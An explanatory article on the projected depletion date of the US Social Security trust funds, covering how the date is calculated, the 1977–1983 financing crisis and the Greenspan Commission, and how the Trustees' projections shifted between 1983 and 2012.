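# The Projected Depletion Date of the US Social Security Trust Fund and What Its Stability Shows About Long-Range Forecasting

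## How the trust fund works and how its depletion date is calculated

Social Security is the US public insurance program that pays monthly benefits to retired workers, the families of workers who have died, and people whose disabilities keep them from working. About 70 million people received a payment in December 2025, and about 185 million workers paid the program's tax that year. Since 2021 the program has cost more than it has taken in, and reserves from earlier decades have covered the difference. If Congress does not change the law, those reserves will run out, and a board of trustees publishes an estimate each year of when that will happen.

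The depletion date, which newspapers tend to call the insolvency date, is the trustees' estimate of when the trust fund's reserves will run out. In every report since 2012, the trustees have put it between 2033 and 2035 for the program as a whole. In earlier decades, their estimates ranged from 2029 to beyond the 75 years that the projections cover. This history raises the question of how much more we should trust a long-range forecast because it has stayed stable. Answering that requires knowing how the date is calculated, and the arithmetic is fairly simple.

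### Money in, money out

Most of the trust fund's income comes from a payroll tax of 12.4 percent of earnings. Employers and employees each pay 6.2 percent, and self-employed people pay the whole amount. The tax applies only to earnings up to a yearly maximum, which is $184,500 in 2026 and usually rises with average wages. In 2025 the tax brought in $1,322.6 billion, or 91 percent of all income, according to the Social Security Trustees in *The 2026 Annual Report of the Board of Trustees* (2026).

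A smaller stream of income comes from the tax retirees pay on their benefits. In *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026), a plain-language summary, the Social Security and Medicare Trustees explain that single people with incomes above $25,000, and couples above $32,000, must count up to half of their benefits as taxable income. The tax on that portion goes back to Social Security. Better-off beneficiaries count up to 85 percent, and the tax on the extra portion goes to Medicare's hospital fund. The thresholds do not rise with inflation, so more retirees cross them over time. Social Security received $57.8 billion from this tax in 2025, and the Trustees expect it to receive $128.4 billion in 2035.

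The rest of the income is interest on the reserves, which was $68.9 billion in 2025. Benefits made up 99 percent of that year's $1,609.5 billion cost. Administration accounted for 0.4 percent, and a transfer to the separate pension program for railroad workers accounted for about the same share.

The reserves consist almost entirely of government bonds. Federal law requires the Treasury to invest the money in interest-bearing federal securities, and it does so through "special issues", which it sells only to the trust funds. Each day's tax receipts go into short-term certificates that mature on the following June 30. On that day the Treasury moves whatever the program does not need for benefits into longer-term bonds, at an interest rate equal to the average market yield on federal debt that matures in more than four years. The bonds issued on June 30, 2025 pay 4.5 percent interest.

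The Treasury puts the cash it receives for the trust fund's bonds into its general fund. When benefits exceed the program's own income, the trust fund redeems bonds and the Treasury supplies the cash. One can think of the reserves as the amount the program may still draw from the government beyond its own tax revenue. Depletion is the point when that amount reaches zero.

The projected date also affects when the Treasury sets the bonds to mature. Officials normally spread the maturities evenly over the next 15 years. In June 2025 they spread the retirement fund's bonds over only eight years, 2026 through 2033, because the fund was projected in 2024 to run out within the usual 15.

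### Two funds in law, one by convention

Social Security has two trust funds. The Old-Age and Survivors Insurance fund (OASI) pays retirees and survivors, and the Disability Insurance fund (DI) pays disabled workers and their families. Of the 12.4 percent payroll tax, 10.6 percentage points go to OASI and 1.8 to DI. During 2025, OASI reserves fell by $200.0 billion, to $2,338.3 billion, while DI reserves rose by $39.8 billion, to $223.0 billion.

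Neither fund may spend the other's money or borrow to pay benefits. The "combined" fund, OASDI, is an accounting convention that adds the two together as if money could flow between them. The Social Security Trustees acknowledge that a combined depletion date assumes a change in the law to allow such transfers.

The convention of combining the two funds has some historical basis. When the disability fund (DI) nearly ran out, Congress let the funds borrow or gave DI a larger share of the payroll tax, according to *Highlights of the 2026 Report* (2026) by the National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare. The committee, an advocacy group, looks at both funds together for that reason. Still, the combined date is hypothetical, and under current law retirees' checks would shrink on the OASI date.

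### From a yearly sum to a date

The accounting rule for any year is:

closing reserves = opening reserves + income (including interest) − cost

For the combined funds in 2025, starting reserves of $2,721.5 billion plus income of $1,449.3 billion minus costs of $1,609.5 billion leaves $2,561.3 billion at the end of the year.

To calculate the depletion date, the actuaries estimate income and cost for 2026, apply the rule, use the closing balance as the opening balance for 2027, and repeat the process for each later year. The figures below come from the Social Security Trustees' *Operations of the Combined OASI and DI Trust Funds, in Current Dollars* (2026). The 2025 row shows actual results, and the other rows are projections.

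| Year | Opening reserves ($bn) | Income except interest ($bn) | Interest ($bn) | Cost ($bn) | Closing reserves ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2,721.5 | 1,380.4 | 68.9 | 1,609.5 | 2,561.3 |
| 2026 | 2,561.3 | 1,426.2 | 67.0 | 1,696.8 | 2,357.7 |
| 2027 | 2,357.7 | 1,479.9 | 63.4 | 1,798.7 | 2,102.2 |
| 2028 | 2,102.2 | 1,569.6 | 57.9 | 1,894.4 | 1,835.3 |
| 2029 | 1,835.3 | 1,651.4 | 51.8 | 1,990.0 | 1,548.5 |
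| 2030 | 1,548.5 | 1,733.2 | 45.1 | 2,086.5 | 1,240.2 |
| 2031 | 1,240.2 | 1,817.7 | 37.9 | 2,183.8 | 912.0 |
| 2032 | 912.0 | 1,903.9 | 29.1 | 2,285.6 | 559.4 |
| 2033 | 559.4 | 1,995.3 | 16.9 | 2,388.7 | 182.9 |

The combined funds would enter 2034 with $182.9 billion. The Trustees expect taxes of $2,081.3 billion that year against a cost of $2,493.4 billion, a gap of about $412 billion, so the money cannot last until December. If the gap opened evenly through the year, the reserves would be gone in a little over five months, around the middle of June. The official answer is the third quarter. The difference is probably a matter of timing within the year, since receipts do not arrive evenly. (The Treasury, for one, hands over the estimated income tax on benefits at the start of each quarter.)

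The reserves are projected to fall by $203.6 billion in 2026 and by $376.5 billion in 2033. The decline speeds up partly because the fund earns less interest as it holds fewer bonds, but mostly because there are fewer workers for each beneficiary. From 1974 to 2008, between 3.2 and 3.4 workers paid in for each person drawing benefits. The ratio was about 2.6 in 2025, and the Trustees expect it to be about 1.9 by 2075, as people born in years of lower birth rates replace the baby boomers in the workforce.

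To compare years, actuaries measure the program's cost and its income other than interest as percentages of taxable payroll, the total earnings subject to Social Security tax. These percentages are called the cost rate and the income rate. The Trustees project the cost rate to rise from 15.37 percent in 2026 to 20.45 percent in 2085. They project the income rate to rise only from 12.91 percent in 2026 to 13.45 percent in 2100, because Congress fixed the tax rate in law.

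Another standard measure is the trust fund ratio, the reserves at the start of a year as a percentage of that year's cost. At 100 percent, the reserves equal a full year's cost, which the Trustees consider a reasonable cushion against a recession or other shock. The combined ratio was 151 percent at the start of 2026. The Trustees project that it will fall to 92 percent at the start of 2029 and 7 percent at the start of 2034.

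### What happens on the date

If the trust fund ran out, Social Security would keep paying benefits because workers and employers would still pay the tax that funds them. *Social Security* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, explains that the program could then pay out only what it receives in revenue. The payable share is the percentage of scheduled benefits that this revenue would cover. For the combined funds in 2034, it is roughly $2,081.3 billion divided by $2,493.4 billion, or 83 percent.

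In their 2026 report, the Social Security Trustees project that the OASI fund will run out in the fourth quarter of 2032, one quarter earlier than in the 2025 report. Its income would then cover 78 percent of scheduled benefits. The combined funds would run out in the third quarter of 2034, the same quarter as in the previous report, and income would then cover 83 percent of benefits. As costs keep growing, these shares would fall to 62 percent for OASI and 65 percent for the combined funds in 2100. The Trustees do not expect the DI fund to run out within the 75-year projection period.

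The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a budget watchdog, warns in its *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) of an "automatic 22% benefit cut" in 2032. That is the share of scheduled benefits left unpaid if 78 percent is payable. "Automatic" may make the mechanics sound more settled than they are, because the Trustees note that current law leaves some of the fund's operations after depletion poorly defined. They also note that smaller benefits would bring in less income tax on benefits, which would widen the shortfall slightly.

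### Who makes the projection, and how sure they are

The Social Security Act sets up a Board of Trustees with six seats. The Secretaries of the Treasury, Labor, and Health and Human Services and the Commissioner of Social Security hold four of them. The President appoints members of the public to the other two with the Senate's consent, but both have been empty since July 2015. The Trustees choose the assumptions for the projections, and the Social Security Administration's Office of the Chief Actuary does the technical work.

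The projections run for 75 years, from 2026 through 2100 in the latest report, because that covers the remaining lifetime of nearly everyone now in the program. They depend on assumptions about births, deaths, immigration, wages, prices, employment, interest rates and disability. The intermediate assumptions are the Trustees' best estimates. The Trustees also publish a low-cost set, in which nearly everything turns out well for the program's finances, and a high-cost set, in which nearly everything turns out badly.

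| | Low-cost | Intermediate | High-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, 2050 onward | 2.10 | 1.75 | 1.40 |
| Yearly fall in death rates | 0.27% | 0.73% | 1.24% |
| Yearly growth in real wages | 1.74% | 1.14% | 0.53% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| OASI reserves run out | 2035 | 2032 | 2031 |
| Combined reserves run out | 2048 | 2034 | 2032 |

(A faster fall in death rates counts as high-cost because people who live longer draw benefits for longer.)

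The low-cost assumptions, which are favorable on every count, delay depletion of the combined funds by fourteen years, while the high-cost assumptions, which are unfavorable on every count, bring it forward by only two. Under the low-cost assumptions, the yearly shortfall shrinks from $179.6 billion in 2026 to $48.5 billion in 2035, so the remaining $1.27 trillion can last for many more years. Under the high-cost assumptions, the shortfall passes $500 billion in 2031 and the reserves run out a few months later. OASI alone lasts only until 2035, even under the low-cost assumptions.

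The Trustees call outcomes as extreme as the outer scenarios unlikely, but they do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. To estimate probabilities, they run 5,000 computer simulations. Each run draws a separate year-by-year path for the main variables. An equation for each variable ties it to its own recent values and adds random variation of about the size found in the historical data, which cover anywhere from 25 to more than 100 years. Since the 2021 report, each run has also drawn its own long-run averages, so a single run can have, say, weak wage growth for decades. The combined reserves run out between 2032 and 2039 in 95 percent of the runs, and the median year is 2034.

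That is a narrow band. With the random part switched off, each equation returns the intermediate assumption, so the agreement between the median and the official date is nearly built into the model and is not independent support for the Social Security Trustees' best estimate. The band shows how much scatter to expect if the center is about right. The Trustees also warn that the future will probably bring large shifts that the historical data do not contain, so the true range may be wider.

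### The actuarial balance

The depletion date is when the reserves run out, while the actuarial balance measures the size of the gap over the whole 75 years. The calculation starts with the opening reserves plus all non-interest income over the period, then subtracts all costs and one more year's cost as a final reserve. The result is divided by taxable payroll for the period. All amounts are in present value, meaning what a future amount is worth today after allowing for interest. A negative balance is called an actuarial deficit.

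Suppose a simplified program runs for ten years and earns no interest. Each year it has a taxable payroll of $100, tax income of $13 and costs of $15, and it starts with $10 in reserves. Over the ten years, income plus starting reserves come to $140, while costs plus a final reserve equal to one year's cost come to $165. The $25 gap is 2.5 percent of the $1,000 total payroll, so the actuarial balance is −2.5 percent. The reserves fall by $2 a year and run out at the end of year five.

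If the cost in years six through ten rises to $17, costs plus the final reserve rise to $177 and the balance worsens to −3.7 percent, but the reserves still run out at the end of year five. Events after the depletion date can change the balance a great deal, but they cannot change the date.

The *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* applies the same calculation to the real program. The gap is $30.5 trillion in present value and taxable payroll is $690.4 trillion, which gives a balance of −4.42 percent, compared with −3.82 percent a year earlier. The 75-year deficit grew by about a sixth, but the combined depletion date stayed in the same quarter of 2034. The largest single cause of the growth was a lower assumption about births, 1.75 children per woman instead of 1.90, which accounts for 0.33 percentage points. This change has little effect on the depletion date because children born in 2027 would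 pay little payroll tax before 2034.

Another 0.07 points came from moving the valuation period forward a year. Each new report drops a year that has passed and adds a distant one, in this case 2100, when the Trustees expect an unusually large shortfall. This makes the balance a little worse every year, even if the actuaries learn nothing new.

The deficit also roughly indicates how large a tax increase or benefit cut would be needed. To keep the combined funds solvent through 2100, Congress would have to immediately raise the payroll tax from 12.40 to 16.65 percent, cut all scheduled benefits by 25.2 percent, or combine the two. The tax increase is slightly smaller than the 4.42 percent deficit mainly because solvency alone does not require a reserve equal to a year's cost at the end of the period. If Congress waited until 2034, it would have to raise the tax rate to 17.30 percent.

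### A statement about current law

The projections show what would happen if current tax rates and benefit formulas stayed in place. The Trustees are not predicting that Congress will leave the law unchanged, and they recommend in the same report that it act. They include new laws only after enactment. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, signed on July 4, 2025, lowered income taxes for many retirees, which reduced revenue from taxing benefits. It first affected the projections in the 2026 report, where it added 0.16 percentage points to the 75-year deficit.

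This makes the date hard to score as a forecast. If Congress raises taxes in 2031 and the reserves never reach zero, the projection of 2032 will not have been wrong, because it applied only if the law stayed the same. The component projections, such as next year's income or the cost five years out, are easier to check against what happened, though new laws affect those too.

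## The 1977 rescue that failed within five years, and the law of 1983

In November 1982 Social Security's retirement fund did not have enough money to pay one month of benefits. Less than five years earlier, Congress had passed a rescue that forecasters expected to keep the program solvent for about half a century. Most projected depletion dates are still in the future or no longer apply because Congress changed the law, but this shortage happened, so we can compare the projections with the outcome.

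### The rescue of 1977

Until 1972, benefits rose only when Congress voted an increase, and the actuaries assumed that wages would stay level. Wages usually grew, so the program took in more than estimated, and the extra money covered mistakes. In 1972 Congress tied benefits to consumer prices, and the actuaries had to start assuming that wages would grow. The Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Data and Materials Related to Social Security Financing* (1982) explains that this removed the margin for error.

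By 1975 the program was paying out more than it received. Forecasters expected DI to run out by early 1979 and OASI in the early 1980s. Congress responded with the Social Security Amendments of 1977, which raised the payroll tax in steps, lifted the ceiling on taxable earnings and slowed the growth of future benefits. According to the Congressional Research Service, projections at the time showed these changes correcting the program's finances for about 50 years.

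The plan had a weak spot at the beginning. The largest tax increases would not take effect until 1985 and 1990, and reserves would stay low until then. The Senate Finance Committee's staff later set the 1977 projection of the combined trust fund ratio beside the record:

| Start of year | Projected in 1977 | Actual, or latest estimate in December 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 26% | 25% |
| 1981 | 25% | 18% |
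| 1982 | 30% | 15% |
| 1983 | 36% | 11% (estimate) |
| 1985 | 45% | −4% (projection) |
| 1987 | 59% | −9% (projection) |

(A negative ratio is theoretical. It measures how much the funds would have had to find elsewhere.)

### Why a few bad years were enough

The economy did much worse than the forecasters had assumed. The Congressional Research Service gives the figures for 1980:

| | Forecast in 1977 | What happened |
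|---|---|---|
| Rise in consumer prices | 4.7% | 13.5% |
| Change in real wages | +2.4% | −4.9% |
| Unemployment rate | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Real wages are wages adjusted for inflation. Before that adjustment, wages rose by about 8.6 percent, more than the 7.1 percent implied by the forecast, so tax revenue from a typical worker's pay held up. The big mistake was in the price forecast, because benefits rose automatically with prices. The House Ways and Means Committee estimated that each extra percentage point of inflation cost the trust funds about $1.5 billion, and that 1980's increase alone cost about $13 billion more than predicted.

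Unemployment did less damage. The actuaries estimated that each extra point of unemployment reduced tax revenue by about $1.8 billion, so the forecast error of 1.9 points cost roughly $3.4 billion, or perhaps double that after counting people who kept their jobs but worked fewer hours.

The official estimates caught up in stages. The Society of Actuaries (1980) found that, across three successive Trustees reports, the estimates for 1980 stayed in a fairly narrow range while those for 1981 and 1982 became materially worse. Around 1979 the Congressional Budget Office still expected Social Security and Medicare's hospital fund to run a combined surplus of $27 billion over the five years from 1980.

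A larger reserve could have absorbed the shock. In 1970 the combined funds held slightly more than a year's worth of benefits, but by 1980 they held only a quarter of that. The funds could not spend all of this, because benefit checks went out early in the month while payroll taxes arrived throughout it. A fund needed about 9 percent of a year's cost on hand to pay benefits on time.

Dwight Bartlett, then the program's chief actuary, reported in *Current Developments in Social Security Financing* that OASI held $24.7 billion at the end of 1979, or 23 percent of the coming year's cost. The 9 percent floor was a little under $10 billion, so OASI could lose about $15 billion before reaching it. The inflation error of 1980 cost the trust funds nearly that much, and OASI paid most of the benefits. The cost also recurred, because a cost-of-living increase raises every later check.

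This is also why the depletion date could jump from the 2020s to the early 1980s while the long-range outlook changed much less. The 1977 plan required the program to get through a few lean years before the new taxes built up the reserves. *Social Security Financing Reform* (Koitz 1997) reports that the 75-year deficit was 1.45 percent of payroll when the 1977 law passed and 2.09 percent in early 1983. The Senate staff's long-range figures from December 1982 still showed a combined ratio of 179 percent in 2015 and reserves running out a few years after 2025, even though the program had no way to get through the 1980s.

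### The warning and the loans

In June 1980 the Trustees reported that, even under their most optimistic assumptions, OASI would be unable to pay full benefits by late 1981 or early 1982. Bartlett acknowledged that the safety margin for the early 1980s had been known in 1977 to be thin. The Trustees asked Congress to shift some tax revenue from DI to OASI and to let the funds lend to each other.

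Congress made the shift in October 1980, for 1980 and 1981 only. The House Ways and Means Committee expected it to keep OASI paying for about another year, from late 1981 to late 1982. In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed a package that relied heavily on benefit cuts, including a larger reduction for people who retired before 65. Congress gave it little serious attention, according to Svahn and Ross, in *Social Security Amendments of 1983*. (Svahn ran the Social Security Administration during most of this period.)

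In December 1981 Congress allowed OASI to borrow from DI and from Medicare's hospital fund, but only until the end of 1982, and the loans could cover benefits no more than six months ahead. The next spring, the Social Security Board of Trustees' *1982 Annual Report* (1982) projected that without loans OASI would be unable to pay some benefits on time beginning in late 1982, and that even with them it would fail to make the payment due on July 1, 1983.

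When November's benefits came due, OASI had $11 billion available, less than one month's cost. On November 5, 1982, it borrowed $581 million from DI, the first interfund loan in the program's history. On December 7, it borrowed another $3.4 billion from the hospital fund. By the end of the year OASI had borrowed $17.5 billion, enough to pay benefits through June.

On April 20, 1983, a little over ten weeks before the July payment, President Reagan signed the law that ended the crisis. Congress could have delayed longer by extending the loans. The Senate staff estimated that this would have kept retirement checks going through 1983, after which all three funds would have run short together in early to mid-1984.

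### The Greenspan Commission

Reagan had created the National Commission on Social Security Reform in December 1981, after his own proposals failed. People usually call it the Greenspan Commission after its chairman, the economist Alan Greenspan. The president, the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House each chose five members, no more than three of them from the same party.

The commission met nine times in 1982. In November its members agreed that the program needed $150 billion to $200 billion in new revenue or savings during the 1980s and had a 75-year deficit of 1.80 percent of payroll. They could not agree on a solution, and by the last formal meeting in December many people thought the commission had failed.

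A smaller group then negotiated with White House officials, partly in secret. It included Greenspan, Senators Robert Dole and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, Representative Barber Conable and Robert Ball, a former Social Security commissioner. Reagan extended the commission's deadline twice. Twelve of the commission's 15 members endorsed the resulting package, which closed about two-thirds of the long-range deficit and left Congress to find the rest.

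Ball said that the commission had essentially deadlocked, and he rejected the view, often repeated, that it was a model of bipartisan compromise. He listed the threat of insolvency among the reasons the later talks succeeded. Koitz, who was an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, thought that threat might have been "the real catalyst for action."

### What Congress changed

The 1983 amendments combined tax increases with benefit cuts. Congress:

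- delayed the 1983 cost-of-living increase by six months and moved later increases to January;
- brought forward payroll tax increases already in the law and raised the rate for self-employed people to match the combined rate for employers and employees;
- brought newly hired federal civilian workers and the employees of nonprofit organizations into the program;
- made up to half of benefits taxable for people with higher incomes and gave the revenue to the trust funds;
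- raised the age for full retirement benefits from 65 to 67, phased in so that the higher age applies to people born in 1960 or later.

A higher retirement age was the main addition to the commission's package, and it closed most of the remaining long-range gap. The House approved it by 228 votes to 202, then rejected, by 296 to 132, an alternative that would have raised the payroll tax in 2010 instead.

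### Two sets of assumptions

Many members of Congress had voted for the tax increases of 1977 and felt misled by the projections behind them. In 1983 the committees therefore asked the actuaries to test the new bills over the near term under the pessimistic assumptions as well as the intermediate ones. For the 75-year balance, they used only the intermediate assumptions.

The House committee's bill was projected to leave reserves in 1988 at 22 percent of a year's cost under intermediate assumptions and 9 percent under pessimistic ones, the bare minimum for paying benefits on time. The deputy chief actuary warned the committee that benefits might be late around the end of 1987.

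Partly in response, Congress added a "stabilizer" to address the problem of 1980, when prices rose faster than wages. If reserves fall below a set share of a year's cost (15 percent at first, and 20 percent from 1989), the cost-of-living increase follows either prices or average wages, whichever rose less. The stabilizer has never taken effect. The economy grew faster and inflation fell further than expected, so reserves at the start of 1990 were 75 percent of a year's cost, compared with 39 percent in the 1983 intermediate projection.

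The Trustees' 1983 report showed a 75-year surplus of only 0.02 percent of payroll under the intermediate assumptions, and a deficit of 3.51 percent with depletion in 2027 under the pessimistic ones. Politics strongly influenced the choice between the two sets of assumptions. In 1981 the administration had circulated "worst case" projections, which many people saw as an excuse for deep benefit cuts. Some of the program's supporters wanted to shorten the 75-year period because they did not believe estimates that far out. Given these disputes, Koitz writes, agreeing on the intermediate assumptions was a major accomplishment. The next Trustees report showed a small deficit instead of a surplus.

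How much Congress understood about the later years is disputed. Munnell (2026), in *Why Social Security Faces a Financial Reckoning*, argues that policymakers knew the early surpluses would eventually run out and that their successors would have to act again. Koitz found that the committees' reports gave year-by-year estimates only through 1992. Discussions focused on the 75-year average, with very little understanding that decades of deficits would follow decades of surpluses.

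Koitz has stronger evidence about what the committees saw, since year-by-year figures for the new law over the full period first appeared three months after it passed. The actuaries presumably understood the pattern. Munnell's broader verdict that the negotiators did "a pretty good job" does not depend on who was right about this.

### Scoring the two projections

The 1977 projection of about 50 years of solvency was far too optimistic, and the Trustees withdrew it in less than three. Their 1980 warning was much more accurate. They expected OASI to run short in late 1981 or early 1982, and Congress then delayed the shortfall by about a year by moving tax revenue from DI. The first emergency loan came in November 1982, almost exactly when the shortfall was expected after that delay.

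Some of that accuracy was probably luck, because Congress cut benefits in 1981, which helped the fund, and a second recession hurt it. Still, the warning had two advantages over the 1977 promise, in that it looked only about 18 months ahead and held under every set of assumptions the Trustees used. Comparing results across those sets of assumptions is a useful check on any depletion date. By that standard, today's OASI date is better supported than the combined date, which moves much further under the low-cost assumptions.

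In 1980 the Trustees were still too hopeful about the remedy. Under their intermediate assumptions, loans from DI and the hospital fund would have carried OASI through the decade, but by December 1982 the Senate staff expected all three funds together to fail in 1984. Anyone who discounted the warning because the Trustees had been wrong in 1977 would have been mistaken, because the earlier error had made the program look too healthy.

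Congress passed temporary measures in 1980 and 1981, each of which delayed the shortfall by months or about a year, so the lack of a lasting fix did not mean that it doubted the warnings. It accepted tax increases and a higher retirement age only when Social Security was weeks from missing a payment. By early 1982, nearly two years of warnings had led to no lasting solution and no checks had been missed, but the warnings were still correct.

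## How far the date moved between 1983 and 2012

Congress based the 1983 law on projections that showed the trust funds lasting 75 years. By 1985 the Trustees were again projecting a depletion date, and over the next 27 years they moved it from 2049 to 2029, then to 2042, and then to 2033.

The Social Security Trustees list the combined depletion dates in an appendix to each yearly report. The table below shows those dates beside the 75-year actuarial balance from the same report, as given in Chu and Burkhalter (2026), *Disaggregation of Changes in the Long-Range Actuarial Balance*, a note from the Social Security Administration's actuarial office.

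| Report | Combined reserves run out | Years away | Actuarial balance (% of taxable payroll) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | none | – | +0.02 |
| 1984 | none | – | −0.06 |
| 1985 | 2049 | 64 | −0.41 |
| 1986 | 2051 | 65 | −0.44 |
| 1987 | 2051 | 64 | −0.62 |
| 1988 | 2048 | 60 | −0.58 |
| 1989 | 2046 | 57 | −0.70 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 | −0.91 |
| 1991 | 2041 | 50 | −1.08 |
| 1992 | 2036 | 44 | −1.46 |
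| 1993 | 2036 | 43 | −1.46 |
| 1994 | 2029 | 35 | −2.13 |
| 1995 | 2030 | 35 | −2.17 |
| 1996 | 2029 | 33 | −2.19 |
| 1997 | 2029 | 32 | −2.23 |
| 1998 | 2032 | 34 | −2.19 |
| 1999 | 2034 | 35 | −2.07 |
| 2000 | 2037 | 37 | −1.89 |
| 2001 | 2038 | 37 | −1.86 |
| 2002 | 2041 | 39 | −1.87 |
| 2003 | 2042 | 39 | −1.92 |
| 2004 | 2042 | 38 | −1.89 |
| 2005 | 2041 | 36 | −1.92 |
| 2006 | 2040 | 34 | −2.02 |
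| 2007 | 2041 | 34 | −1.95 |
| 2008 | 2041 | 33 | −1.70 |
| 2009 | 2037 | 28 | −2.00 |
| 2010 | 2037 | 27 | −1.92 |
| 2011 | 2036 | 25 | −2.22 |
| 2012 | 2033 | 21 | −2.67 |

"None" means that reserves lasted through the whole 75-year window. Some charts show other dates for the mid-1980s, possibly because of a misreading. For example, a table by Koitz lists 2050 for 1984, but that date is for DI alone. Koitz's combined dates match the official list in every year through 1997.

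The 1983 projection implied a depletion date just beyond its window. It showed the trust fund ratio falling from 538 percent in 2020 to 54 percent by 2060, and Robert Myers, a former chief actuary, pointed out that the funds would have run out a few years later. Between 1983 and 1985, the projected date therefore moved from the early 2060s to 2049, a large change but a smaller one than a move from "solvent" to a date suggests.

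From 1985 on, the date changed in 21 of the 27 new reports. The largest change was in 1994, when the date moved seven years earlier. Oddly, every report from 1994 to 2008 put depletion between 32 and 39 years away. Depletion came only two years closer over those 14 years.

### Why the balance worsens when nothing goes wrong

The depletion date and the balance often move separately. The Trustees reported nearly the same balance in 1997 and 2011, −2.23 and −2.22 percent, but the depletion dates were seven years apart. Between 2001 and 2003, the balance worsened slightly while the projected date became four years later.

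Much of the mismatch comes from the valuation period, the 75-year window over which the actuaries measure the balance. The simplified ten-year program described earlier had $13 of tax income a year, and in one version its yearly costs rose from $15 to $17 in year six. That version had a gap of $37, or −3.7 percent of payroll, and its reserves ran out at the end of year five.

If one year passes exactly as projected, the window then covers years two to eleven, and the program starts it with $8 in reserves. Income plus reserves total $138. Costs are $162, and the final reserve of one year's cost adds $17, for a total of $179. The gap is now $41 and the balance is −4.1 percent, but the reserves still run out at the end of year five.

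The $2 deficit of year one left the window, but opening reserves also fell by $2, so the two cancel out. The remaining change is the $4 deficit added by year eleven. Interest and growing payrolls complicate this in the real program without changing the main effect. Chu and Burkhalter likewise explain that the program's balance would have fallen from one year to the next after 1983 even if every projection had come true, mainly because each new final year has a large deficit.

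Koitz gave a slightly different explanation in 1997, writing that the average worsens because a surplus year drops off the start of the period as a deficit year is added at the end. That was accurate for the method in use in 1983, when the actuaries averaged 75 yearly cost rates and left out the reserves. Since 1988 they have counted the opening reserves, so a past surplus stays in the calculation as money in the fund.

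The effect has added between 0.03 and 0.08 percentage points of payroll to the deficit every time. From the 1984 report through the 2012 report, it adds up to about 1.7 points of a total worsening of 2.7. Through 2026 it comes to 2.51 points out of 4.44, so 56 percent of the growth in the headline deficit since 1983 would have happened even with perfect foresight.

Moving the projection window forward can't change the depletion date. If every projection comes true, the actuaries start next year from the reserves they expected, apply the same income and costs, and reach zero in the same year. A new window can only reveal a depletion date that fell beyond the end of the old one. The 1983 projection implied depletion in the early 2060s, beyond its window, so that date would have appeared within a few years even if nobody had revised an assumption.

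Official summaries sometimes blur the distinction between the actuarial deficit and the depletion date. The Social Security Trustees (2011) gave a single list of causes for a 0.30-point rise in the deficit and a depletion date one year earlier: lower death rates at advanced ages, a slower recovery, and the move to a new valuation period. The new valuation period affects only the deficit. Between the 2012 and 2013 reports, the date stayed at 2033 while the actuarial balance changed, and the Social Security Trustees' *2025 OASDI Trustees Report* (2025) attributes the whole net change in the balance to the valuation period.

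Adding up Chu and Burkhalter's yearly figures for four stretches of reports gives a rough ledger of what changed the outlook:

| Cause of change in the balance | 1984–1997 | 1998–2003 | 2004–2008 | 2009–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New laws and regulations | +0.16 | 0 | 0 | +0.14 |
| Valuation period | −0.71 | −0.44 | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| Demographic data and assumptions | +0.77 | −0.09 | +0.05 | −0.35 |
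| Economic data and assumptions | −0.77 | +0.59 | −0.14 | −0.42 |
| Disability data and assumptions | −0.75 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Methods and program data | −0.92 | +0.19 | +0.59 | −0.03 |
| Total | −2.25 | +0.31 | +0.22 | −0.97 |
| Depletion date at start and end | none → 2029 | 2029 → 2042 | 2042 → 2041 | 2041 → 2033 |

(Rounding keeps some columns from adding up exactly.)

The ledger tracks the balance, so it is an imperfect guide to the depletion date. A change that takes effect mostly in the 2060s counts in full in the ledger but may not move the date. Still, apart from the valuation period, the rows show what the actuaries changed their minds about.

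### Down to 2029

In *Actuarial Status of the OASI and DI Trust Funds*, Ballantyne (1984), the program's chief actuary, called Social Security financially sound over 75 years on all but the most pessimistic assumptions. The actuarial balance had already slipped to −0.06 percent, but the funds were not projected to run out in that period. Both could be true because the averaging method did not count all the interest that early surpluses would earn.

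The next year the actuaries corrected their estimate of the ages at which immigrants arrive. Changes in method and data, mostly that correction, lowered the balance by 0.33 points, and the actuaries now projected depletion in 2049. In 1986 the date moved two years later even though the balance got slightly worse. In 1988 the actuaries returned to present values, which allow fully for interest, and the balance improved by 0.04 points while the date moved three years earlier.

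From 1989 the decline was steadier. Less favorable economic assumptions caused most of the change in 1989 and 1990 and some of it in 1991, when the actuaries also began to count the cost of ending the valuation period with a year's reserve. That requirement lowers the balance but doesn't affect the date, for the same reason that the valuation period doesn't. In 1992 more disability claims and a new way of projecting average benefits moved the date five years earlier, to 2036.

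The Social Security Administration's official announcement, *Annual Trust Fund Reports* (1992), still stressed solvency well into the next century and quoted the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, on the "continued substantial growth of the trust funds". He was right that the funds were growing, since they were taking in far more than they paid out, and their projected depletion was decades away.

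The Trustees attribute the seven-year drop in 1994 to three changes. They lowered the assumed rate of real wage growth, raised the assumed rate at which workers become disabled, and replaced the sample of workers' earnings histories used to project future retirees' benefits. Chu and Burkhalter put the combined effect of methods and program data at 0.31 points, economic changes at 0.18 and disability at 0.11.

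Wage growth matters because payroll tax revenue rises with wages at once, while benefits respond late. A worker's starting benefit reflects wages over a career, and after that it rises only with prices. If real wages grow slowly, the program collects less and still owes pensions to people who retired earlier. Koitz compared the assumptions in the 1983 and 1997 reports:

| Long-range assumption | 1983, intermediate | 1983, pessimistic | 1997, intermediate |
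|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly wage growth | 5.5% | 6.0% | 4.4% |
| Yearly price growth | 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Real wage growth (the difference) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Children per woman | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Net immigrants per year | 400,000 | 350,000 | 900,000 |

By 1997 the Trustees' best estimate of real wage growth was below the rate they had called pessimistic in 1983. This worsened the balance, but more immigration improved it, and demographic changes as a whole added 0.77 points over these years.

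The 1983 pessimistic projection had the funds running out in 2027, and the 1997 best estimate was 2029. Koitz calls the resemblance accidental because the assumptions were so different. The 1983 date came from assuming many more old people and fewer children, while the 1997 date came from slow wage growth and costlier benefits.

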